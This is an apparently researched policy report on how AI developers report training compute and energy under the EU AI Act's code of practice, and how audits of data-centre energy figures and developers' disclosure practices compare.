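| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only, such as 10²⁴ |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | Same |
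| Compute used for inference on a benchmark task | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Same |
| Methods behind the compute and energy figures | Description | Same |

None of these fields goes to downstream providers, the companies that build products on top of the model.

DeepSeek has not signed the code, but its published figures for V3 show what a completed form might look like. The run's 2.788 million GPU-hours equal about 116,000 chip-days, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. The AI Office would see 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a national authority would see 10²⁴ FLOP and a training time of "1–3 months". Both would see the same energy figure, which could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10³ to 4.1 × 10³ MWh, depending on DeepSeek's assumptions.

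Any entry in that range would satisfy the rule on significant figures, which governs how a provider writes the number but doesn't limit its error. The AI Office could still notice a problem by comparing the reported fields. Dividing 1,070 MWh by 2.788 million GPU-hours gives 384 watts per chip, including the servers and cooling, which is suspiciously low for a chip rated at 700 watts. This check is less precise if the provider rounds its chip-days to one significant figure, as it may. Anything from 95,000 to just under 150,000 chip-days can then be reported as 1 × 10⁵, so the calculated average power could be up to 50% too high.

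The form doesn't define "energy used for training", so the institute that built Olmo 3 could enter the energy for its final runs or for all its work. The Commission's list of which compute to include doesn't apply to the energy field. The institute could explain its choice in the methods field, but the form recommends 100 words there. That is enough to state the chips, hours, power and PUE, but hardly enough to list which failed runs and experiments it counted.

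National authorities get a precise energy figure but only a rough compute figure. An official who knew roughly how much electricity a pretraining run uses per operation could estimate the compute from the energy figure, perhaps more closely than the order of magnitude given on the form. If compute was rounded to protect trade secrets, reporting precise energy use partly undermines that protection.

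### Energy used after training

The form's energy consumption section also covers inference, but in FLOP. Providers choose a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and record the number of operations it takes, measured or estimated on stated hardware. Generating 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3 would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

Oliver and Bommasani explain in a footnote that inference energy depends on more than the model, so the form covers only the part that the model determines. This is partly reasonable, since the same model uses different amounts of electricity on different chips. But a FLOP count is a poor substitute for energy, as the Olmo 3 records showed. The form also has no field for the number of tokens that customers generate, so the AI Office could not use it to estimate a model's annual electricity use.

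The field was controversial because lawyers and companies disagree about whether the Act covers inference. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal paper, described energy from inference as previously unaddressed and proposed an interpretation of the Act that would include it. An industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to delete the field, arguing that the Act "only concerns compute used in model development", but they kept it.

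Annex XI limits its point on compute to training, as the industry submission says, but its point on energy refers to the consumption "of the model" without that limit. On that basis, the drafters could also have required an energy figure for inference. They required only an operation count, which gave neither side what it wanted.

### When a provider can write "N/A"

Providers can enter "N/A" for training energy if they cannot estimate it because a compute or hardware supplier has not given them critical information. They must then disclose what type of information they lack. For example, a developer that rents chips might write that its cloud company would not share the servers' power draw or the building's PUE. The option covers only energy, so the developer must still report its training compute.

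However, the form's instructions say that providers that do not know their energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources they used. Almost every developer knows its GPU-hours, and chip makers publish power ratings, which is enough for a rough estimate. On a strict reading, providers could therefore almost never enter "N/A". The form does not define "critical", and the provider makes the first judgement, which the AI Office learns of only if it requests the entry.

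Bertuzzi (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislature, wrote to the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 29 July 2025. He called the exemption a last-minute loophole that violates the Act and urged the Commission to fix it when it assessed whether the code was adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code, and the exemption is still in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*.

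Lagodinsky's legal argument is strong because Annex XI lets providers estimate their energy use but does not let them leave it out. The drafters' approach has one advantage, because a note on missing information makes the gap clear to the AI Office, while a rough guess written to two significant figures can look more certain than it is. Requiring an estimate as well as the note would have kept that advantage. The code could also have required suppliers of computing power to give their customers energy readings. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other developers and have signed the code, but its transparency chapter does not commit them to do this.

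### Who can see the entries

The AI Office must request entries formally, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it needs at the time. A national authority cannot use the code to request entries directly from the provider. If it supervised a hospital's triage software that ran on another company's model, for example, it could ask the AI Office to request the relevant entries on its behalf. Recipients must keep the information confidential and protect trade secrets. The procedure is designed for supervision under the AI Act, so an energy ministry or grid operator cannot use it to obtain the figures for its own planning.

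Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing what they have documented. By contrast, since 2025 the OECD has published the answers that companies volunteer to a questionnaire under its reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The questionnaire covers research and investment to reduce environmental risks in general terms. It has no field for megawatt-hours or training compute, so a company can complete it without giving any figures that could be compared with another company's.

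### What changed after the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a documentation form and the same basic route to the AI Office as the final text, but the final text changed several of the terms.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Future Commission rules on measurement | Signatories commit to follow them | No separate commitment; providers describe their own method until rules exist |
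| Keeping old versions | Until 10 years after the model's withdrawal from the market | Until 10 years after its release |
| Information the AI Office can request | What is "strictly necessary" for its tasks | What is "necessary", although the form itself still has "strictly necessary" |
| Time to answer the AI Office | "In a timely manner" | The period set in the request |
| Time to answer downstream providers | "In a timely manner" | 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances |

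The shorter retention period matters in practice. If a company released a model in 2026 and withdrew it in 2030, the draft would have required it to keep old records until 2040, but the final code requires it to keep them only until 2036. Dropping the commitment to follow future measurement rules matters less, because such rules would bind providers by law anyway.

### Thresholds that depend on the provider's own count

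A provider's estimate of its training compute also determines which parts of the Act apply to it. The lowest threshold is 10²³ FLOP. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model above this level that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as an indicator. For instance, a model that only transcribes speech would be too specialised to count, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

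Companies that modify someone else's model do not automatically become providers. Under the guidelines, a company normally takes on a provider's duties if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its documentation then covers only the modification. Downstream providers don't receive the compute entry on the form, so the company may not know the original figure. In that case, the guidelines let it use a third of the relevant threshold instead.

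The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that providers should estimate the compute before pretraining starts. For example, a developer that plans to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would estimate 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and should notify the AI Office before training starts.

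The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk without notification from its provider, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, whatever the model's FLOP count. This matters most for models whose estimated compute is just below the threshold, because the permitted 30% error could hide that they crossed it. Any reasonable method would put a model at 10²⁶ FLOP above the threshold.

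More and more models fall into that second group. The third draft of the code assumed that only a small number of models and providers would have systemic-risk duties. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to a change. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If the Commission raised it, the accuracy of self-reported compute would matter for a different and more expensive set of models.

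California and New York have set higher compute thresholds than the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same number. A model like Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold but below both state thresholds. The state laws use compute to identify the developers that must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and they do not require energy figures.

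### Who has signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission does not explain the difference there, but it warns that new signatures can take time to appear. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has not committed to documenting compute and energy as the form prescribes. It must show the Commission by other means that it meets the transparency requirements.

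Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The energy fields are a weak example of overreach, because Annex XI of the Act already requires an energy figure, and the form, which allows "N/A", arguably requires less than the law does. Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

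### Measurement rules that have not arrived

Article 53(5) lets the Commission issue binding rules, known as delegated acts, on how providers should measure and calculate compute and energy, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Euronews (2024) quoted Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the Commission, as saying that once there was a methodology, "we can put this in a delegated act". His colleague Laura Jugel said that the Commission was asking providers to track training energy as a starting point, and had asked standards groups to look for a method to make the records comparable.

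No such rules have followed. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported that an internal Commission document listed the method for estimating energy consumption among the items it had "de-prioritized" for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) noted that this might not rule out adoption in 2026, and that a review of the compute threshold was among the priorities. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the standards groups have not delivered either, and concludes that the detailed requirements for documenting the energy efficiency of AI "have therefore not yet been defined".

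The Commission is still working on a method for measuring AI's energy use and emissions, outside the formal rules. It has paid for a study and consulted companies and researchers on how to cover development, training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The study could also lead to an energy and emissions label for AI models, though the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for one, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

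The delay affects energy figures more than compute figures. Providers at least have the Commission's guidelines for compute, but they have nothing similar for energy. Two signatories can therefore use methods whose results differ several-fold and both comply with the code.

### What the AI Office has asked for so far

The duties to document compute and energy have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirmed. The Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Commission announced on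 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, a step that can precede a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers that the Commission has not named and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The second covered copyright and summaries of training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published such summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

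None of these accounts mentions compute or energy. The AI Office may have requested such entries without announcing it, and Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, writes that the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading information in reply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about a provider's technical documentation, but they are unlikely to complain about the energy entry because the form does not entitle them to see it.

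## Who audits the figures, and what does an audit check?

Outside auditors review some of the figures data centre operators and AI companies publish. Accounting firms review company-wide electricity totals, and certification firms check how operators measure and manage energy in their buildings. A training run is harder to audit because the auditor would need computing logs as well as meter readings. In most schemes the company chooses and pays its auditor, and a field experiment with factories in India found that this arrangement can badly distort audit results.

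### How an auditor checks an energy figure

The certification company Bureau Veritas wrote the audit guide for the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, whose audits were compulsory until 2025. The guide, *Audit Preparation for compliance with the Self-Regulatory Initiative* (2023), covers the audit from the first request for documents to the final calculation.

The auditor needs to know which buildings and equipment a figure covers. The operator supplies a diagram of how energy and water flow through the site and where each meter sits, and the auditor compares it with the operator's formula. The hypothetical site used 120 GWh in total and 100 GWh in its IT equipment, which gives a PUE of 1.20. If the operator had added up only its grid bills, it would have missed 4 GWh from its solar panels and reported a PUE of 1.16.

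The auditor asks for the meters' calibration certificates, maintenance records and details of any failures, including how the operator filled the resulting gaps in the data. An IT meter that reads 2% too high would record 102 GWh instead of 100 and lower the site's calculated PUE to 1.18.

Auditors can't check every reading, so they take samples. The lead auditor works out where errors or missing data are most likely, then decides which records to test and which sites to visit. Bureau Veritas tells auditors to keep the detailed sampling plan from the client, who could otherwise fix only the records on the list. The client does learn the dates of site visits in advance. The guide calls for a visit at a first audit, after a change of ownership, or when errors suggest that one is needed. An auditor can skip even these visits if it records its reasons, so a certificate doesn't prove that anyone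 visited the site.

The auditor also checks the calculation and makes its own estimate. For the hypothetical site, it could add the electricity billed by the utility (116 GWh) to the solar output (4 GWh) and compare the sum with the reported total. IT energy is harder to test because utilities don't bill for it separately, so the auditor depends on the operator's own meters. In an audited PUE, total energy is therefore usually more reliable than IT energy.

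### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors give an opinion, called assurance, on a reported figure at one of two levels. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the figure is correct in all material respects, meaning it has no error large enough to matter to readers. For limited assurance, they do much less work and state only that they found nothing that needs a material correction. Reasonable assurance is strong evidence for a figure, though not proof, and limited assurance is weaker evidence.

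Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, dated 22 June 2026, gives limited assurance on the 2025 environmental figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The firm mainly analysed the data, questioned the staff responsible and studied how Alphabet collects and adds up its numbers. It describes this work as "substantially less in extent" than the examination that reasonable assurance requires.

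| Figure for 2025 | Value | Finest geographical detail |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 43.6 million MWh | Four world regions |
| Emissions from purchased energy, location-based | 15.1 million tonnes | Four world regions |
| Emissions from purchased energy, market-based | 2.8 million tonnes | Four world regions |
| Water taken in | 55.6 million m³ | 40 named data centre locations, plus a total for the rest |

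Data centres used 97% of the electricity, but the reviewed figures don't give the electricity use of any single site. Google's data centres in Council Bluffs, Iowa, took in 6.6 million cubic metres of water, but their electricity use isn't available. The reviewed figures also don't include a PUE for Google's data centres or any data on training runs.

Ernst & Young doesn't state how large an error it would treat as material. At 5%, a common rule of thumb in auditing, the threshold for electricity would be about 2.2 million MWh. That is almost twice what Alphabet's offices and other facilities used, and about 600 times a high estimate for DeepSeek-V3's training run. A company could omit a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's from its total without affecting the result of such a review.

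Electricity totals also depend on which uses a company counts. In data halls that Google rents, Alphabet includes its own servers' electricity in its purchased power, but it reports the 555,000 tonnes of emissions from cooling and lighting in a separate category. At the average carbon intensity of Alphabet's other electricity, those emissions would correspond to about 1.6 million MWh, which the electricity total apparently leaves out. Where Alphabet had no PUE for a rented hall, it used an industry average from an Uptime Institute survey.

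A review tests whether a figure follows its stated method, and companies can write some of the methods themselves. Alphabet reports that renewable sources supplied 100% of its electricity. Its own formula counts 10.6 million MWh of renewable power that was already in local grids, and purchases in one region can cover consumption in another. The renewable electricity that Alphabet allocates to each region covers only 83% of its consumption worldwide and 15% in Asia Pacific. Both sets of figures passed the review because each follows its method, so readers have to judge which method answers their question.

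According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the verification company Apex checks the emissions tool that Amazon's cloud division launched for its customers in April 2026. The tool breaks emissions down by service and region, but not by token. The paper also lists the data that AI providers should publish, and marks outside assurance as optional.

### What 95% meant in the Pact's first round

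In 2023, 95% of the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's early signatories gained certification, which covered their data systems and plans, not their results. Outside auditors had certified only a minority of those companies. An open letter from the Pact (2023) gives the status of each of the 67 operators that signed in the first year.

| Status in July 2023 | Operators | What the Pact required |
|---|---|---|
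| Certified | 11 | A current certificate from an outside auditor |
| Self-certified | 46 | A national trade association's confirmation that a small or medium-sized company had followed the process |
| Pending | 7 | Proof that the operator had hired an auditor and that both expected it to pass |
| Lapsed | 3 | |

The 95% is 64 of 67 operators, including those that were self-certified or pending. Data Center Dynamics' *Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact publishes list of European service providers* (2023) reported the same numbers. Outside auditors had finished auditing 11 operators, or 16%. Those 11 included Amazon, Google, Equinix and Digital Realty, so they probably held much more than 16% of the group's capacity, but the Pact didn't break that down by operator.

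The Pact had approved its audit framework only in late 2022, which partly explains the seven pending cases. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact (2023) also said that two operators had not reported starting the process and that a smaller operator had not confirmed its self-certification. It gave the three operators 60 days to respond.

The industry had considerable influence over its own audits. The Pact's two founding trade associations reviewed and approved the Bureau Veritas guide. Three of the Pact's six board members worked for operators (CyrusOne, Aruba and Digital Realty), all of which were among the 11 companies with outside certificates. Bureau Veritas had issued the first certificate to CyrusOne, whose European head chaired the board. *Sustainable Data Center Services*, a Bureau Veritas marketing page, describes how the firm guided Digital Realty through an "educational" audit.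 This is not evidence that any certificate was wrong, but an auditor has less reason to fail a client it is helping to pass.

The Pact's PUE target applies at "full capacity", which the guide defines as 24 months after opening, however full the site is. Operators can exempt up to 10% of their sites that have been open that long if those sites use less than 75% of their planned capacity. The site with a PUE of 1.44 at quarter load could therefore still pass after two years only if its operator exempted it.

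The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's current rules make certification easier by automatically counting EU certifications or reporting requirements towards the Pact's own certificate if they involve similar controls or tests. If the Pact treats the yearly filing under the Energy Efficiency Directive as similar enough, an operator could get credit towards a "certified" logo for data that no outside auditor has seen.

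### The framework for the EU taxonomy

A data centre can count as a sustainable investment under the EU Taxonomy if it follows the expected practices in the EU Code of Conduct for Data Centres and is independently audited at least every three years. The code had no method for such an audit, so the Commission asked the TIC Council, the trade association of testing and certification companies, to draft one, with advice from a group convened by the Joint Research Centre. *Assessment Framework for Data Centres in the Context of Activity 8.1* (Bertoldi, 2023) presents the resulting method.

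The auditor marks each of 106 practices, with supporting evidence, as compliant, non-compliant, not applicable or replaced by an equivalent, then passes or fails the site. For a colocation landlord to pass, its tenants may have to share technical data about their servers.

The auditor also checks the operator's systems for measuring and reporting energy, but the taxonomy sets no maximum PUE. A site with a PUE of 1.5 could pass if it followed every relevant practice, and one with a PUE of 1.15 could fail. An investor can learn from a pass that an outsider checked how the operator runs the site, but not how much electricity the site uses.

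The audit requirement applies to data centres that claim to help limit climate change. Operators can instead claim that a site is adapted to climate risks such as floods or heat, which requires no audit. For that claim, they must show only best efforts on most of the practices and full adoption of those with the top score of 5.

### Australia's NABERS rating

The National Australian Built Environment Rating System (NABERS) certifies a data centre's actual PUE. The New South Wales government manages it on behalf of Australia's federal, state and territory governments.

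An accredited assessor rates each site on its actual performance. According to NABERS's *Data Centre Sustainability Reporting* (2024), the six levels run from "making a start" at a PUE of 2.42 to "market leader" at 1.07. The hypothetical site, at 1.20, would fall between the top two.

Assessors follow a common rule book, and two consultants quoted in the brochure say the scheme has a "two level audit process" for ratings. The brochure doesn't explain what each level tests, but further checks on the assessors' work are a safeguard that the Bureau Veritas guide doesn't mention. One weakness is that operators can keep their ratings private, so a poor result may never reach the public. Another is that the assessor who rates a site can also advise its owner on how to improve the next rating.

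### What auditing a training run would take

It is unclear whether any outside body audits training compute or training energy. The Pact, the taxonomy framework and NABERS cover data centres, and Ernst & Young's review covers Alphabet as a whole. The compute and energy fields in the EU's Model Documentation Form do not require an auditor's opinion.

An auditor would need records from up to three companies.

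| Question | Records needed | Who normally holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs belong to the run? | Logs of all jobs, including failed and abandoned ones | Developer |
| How many operations did it take? | Token counts, active parameters, measured utilisation | Developer |
| How long did the chips run? | Job logs and chip-hour bills | Developer and cloud provider |
| How much power did the servers draw? | Power logs from chips and racks | Owner of the machines |
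| How much went on cooling and power losses? | Site and IT energy for the weeks of the run | Data centre operator |

Finding work that a developer left out would be harder than checking the work it listed. For Olmo 3, an auditor who tested only the final runs would confirm 1.49 million GPU-hours. To find the other 6.85 million on the same cluster, the auditor would have to compare the listed jobs with all the work run on the cluster over the whole period. A developer that wants an audit would also need to save its power readings from the start.

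Developers have commercial reasons to resist disclosure. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accepts that figures such as training energy and hardware utilisation overlap with information that companies reasonably protect. An audit could help, since an auditor can read confidential records and publish only a conclusion. For example, an auditor could confirm that a model's training compute was below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing the model's size or design.

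### What happens when companies choose their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them all.

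The researchers studied 473 plants over two years and randomly put about half of them under new rules.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings, unannounced |
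| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, typically within a couple of weeks of the audit. Late in the second year they also visited a sample of plants under the existing system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the share in the repeat measurements was 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate was about 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the repeat measurements. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution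 where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants also responded to the new rules by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of audit readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

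Gujarat already required auditors to be certified every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and could revoke their licences for false reports. The Bureau Veritas guide relies on similar measures, such as checks for conflicts of interest and, where a scheme requires it, rotation of auditors. The experiment suggests that such measures may achieve little if the client still chooses and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the measurements.

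Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, and data centres differ from the Gujarat plants they studied in several ways. The plants risked closure if they exceeded a pollution limit, but there is no EU-wide limit on PUE yet, so data centre operators have less reason to want a false figure. The utility's bills also provide an independent record of electricity use, while a pollution reading that nobody took cannot be recovered. Large accounting and certification firms have reputations to lose. Randomly assigning auditors to training runs would also be difficult, because few auditors may have the necessary skills and developers would worry about security.

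The experiment also changed assignment, payment and checking together, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Repeat checks might be the easiest to copy. A regulator could send a second auditor to a random sample of sites and look for clusters of results just inside a grade boundary or just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Clusters would help the regulator choose which reports to check, but they wouldn't prove false reporting, since companies also plan their actual work around thresholds.

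The case for such checks will be stronger if the EU turns its data centre grades into minimum standards. According to Linklaters, the draft rules for the EU label listed partial certification or auditing of operators' data as a possible subject for the 2028 review.

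## How much do AI developers disclose about training?

Most companies that train the largest AI models publish no compute, electricity or emissions figures for their training runs. The main exception is Meta, which publishes GPU-hours and emissions for its Llama models. Some smaller developers publish far more. The forms that the EU's code asks providers to complete have not changed what companies publish, because providers don't have to make the forms public.

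### Scores on compute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Nine compute indicators cover whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final run, the compute used including experiments, the length of the run, the chips, the company that provided them, the energy used, the carbon emissions, the water used, and how the developer divides its computing power among its teams.

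The researchers invited 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the team compiled reports for six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores.

| Compute indicators met (of 9) | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 (100%) | IBM, Writer |
| 4 (44%) | DeepSeek |
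| 2 (22%) | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 1 (11%) | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The 13 companies in the Index average 26%, but IBM and Writer account for 18 of the 30 points awarded. The other 11 average 12%. Only nine companies scored any points, and all nine named their compute provider, so Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI must have earned their single point that way. Amazon and Google run their own clouds, so naming the provider gives readers almost no information. DeepSeek came third because it disclosed the length of the run, the chips, the provider and the split between teams. It did not get the points for compute or energy. Many outside estimates are based on its GPU-hours for V3, but the Index scored a later model, R1.

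A company can score 100% without publishing all nine figures. Wan and colleagues also award the point if a developer states that it lacks a figure and names the company that holds it, or if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. The rule resembles the "N/A" option in the EU's form. It makes a score of zero harder to excuse, because a developer that rents its chips could have earned several points by writing that its cloud company keeps the energy and water readings.

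The Index also found that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers that disclose least about it. This ranking relies on Epoch AI's outside estimates, since the companies publish no totals, but the estimates would have to be very far off to overturn it. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put its own model at $7–8 million. These are small sums for leading developers, so the two complete disclosures cover very little of the electricity that the industry uses for training. They are still informative. IBM spent $2 million, a fifth of its total, on the final pretraining run, which is close to the share of GPU-hours that final runs took for Olmo 3.

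Companies that signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher overall than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more on topics such as usage policies. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, all signatories, scored zero on compute.

### Is disclosure falling?

Luccioni, Alves da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, followed disclosure over a longer period. They took the 754 models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025 that Epoch AI lists as notable, and sorted them into three groups:

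- Direct disclosure, where the developer reported energy use or emissions, whether measured or estimated.
- Indirect disclosure, where the developer published its training compute or released the model's weights, so that outsiders could make an estimate.
- No disclosure, where outsiders had nothing to work from.

Nobody reported energy use or emissions directly between 2010 and 2018, and 17% of models had indirect disclosure. Disclosure improved from 2019, after the first widely read studies of training emissions, and the share of models with direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022. That share then dropped sharply as more developers kept their models proprietary. By early 2025, most notable models again had no disclosure.

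The indirect group includes even developers that release a model's weights but disclose nothing about training. Weights mainly help outsiders measure the electricity needed to run a model, so the share of models whose training energy anyone could estimate is lower than the direct and indirect shares combined.

Luccioni and colleagues also weighted models by use. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, models with no disclosure processed 84% of the tokens in May 2025. Models with indirect disclosure processed 14%, and the one model with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, processed 2%. The share for models with no disclosure could well be higher than 84% among all users, because most people use chatbots through the companies' own apps, where the leading models come from companies that disclose little.

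The average score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the drop may come from a harder test, since only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. Participation is easier to compare across the two years, and it also fell. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

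Some companies have also stopped publishing figures they used to give. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and 570–760 MWh, and emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2025 it reported none of these figures. The 2024 emissions range is too wide to be of much use, but the energy figure looks sound. At the ratio of electricity to compute in Olmo 3's pretraining, the same compute would use roughly 750 MWh, near the top of that range.

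In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked whether this happens between one release and the next. They applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 releases from 17 families of models with downloadable weights, and compared 24 pairs of successive releases. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. On the compute indicators, releases gained credit six times and lost it ten times. DeepSeek scored 6 out of 24 on each of its first three releases, then 5, 4 and 3.

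Only two of the 41 releases met the indicator for compute in the final run. The standard is strict, and some reports that gave GPU-hours failed it because they lacked detail on the method or the stage of training. Olmo 3 lost the point that Olmo 2 had earned, even though Morrison and colleagues published its detailed GPU-hours and power readings in a separate paper. Islam and Zaman worked mainly from technical reports and official documents tied to each release, so a zero in their audit can mean that the figure was published elsewhere. Islam and Zaman used a language model for the first round of coding and checked every entry themselves, but the second author reviewed the first one's scores instead of scoring independently, so the study has no measure of how often two people would agree.

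A third assessment, made for a different purpose, also found little disclosure about compute and energy. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. The scores averaged 97.0% for architecture and 11.5% for compute and energy, and 33 of the 39 models came with no information on energy consumption.

### What small developers publish

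Developers share open models on Hugging Face, a website that has had a standard field for training emissions since 2022. *Hugging Carbon* counted 2,099,013 repositories there, of which 2,422 had the field filled in. Another 126 mentioned energy or emissions in their description, bringing the total to about 0.12% of repositories. This understates disclosure somewhat, because many repositories are copies or compressed versions of other people's models and involved no new training.

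A fairer base is the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads that remain after removing duplicates.

| Information given | Models (of 5,227) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 955 | 18.3% |
| Training emissions, after removing unreliable entries | 292 | 5.6% |
| Running time | 179 | 3.4% |
| Region where training took place | 54 | 1.0% |
| Electricity used | 15 | 0.3% |
| Emissions per unit of electricity | 5 | 0.1% |

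Nearly 20 times as many models come with an emissions figure as with an electricity figure, though an electricity figure is more useful to anyone who wants to check. A reader who sees only "12 tonnes" can't tell whether the developer used little electricity or trained where the grid is clean.

Many of the figures are also wrong. The researchers found 338 models with disclosed emissions and excluded 46 of them, about one in seven. They judged 33 unreliable because of mistakes such as wrong units or misplaced orders of magnitude, and 13 implausible after cross-checks. Nvidia's page for Cosmos-Reason1-7B listed 5,380 tonnes, almost ten times an estimate for GPT-3, though the Nvidia model used about a hundredth of the operations. The page no longer shows the number, but the page for a copy of the model on the same site still does. At the other extreme, the figure for a text-moderation model was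 0.04 grams, about what a single chip's work produces in one second.

*Hugging Carbon* then compared the remaining 292 disclosures with its own estimates. It reports that 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure and 82% within a factor of three, with a median error of 32%. Those percentages exclude the best and worst matches, which the researchers dropped. They say they removed 5% at each end and kept 95%, which is inconsistent, but the difference hardly matters. If the dropped matches are included, about 72% of the 292 are within a factor of two. If all 46 rejected disclosures also count as misses, the share is about 62% of the 338.

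The 72% is a fair measure of the estimation method, since a test of the method should leave out entries with obvious typing errors. However, some of the 13 implausible entries failed a test similar to the method itself. The 62% is a better guide to how far to trust an emissions figure on Hugging Face.

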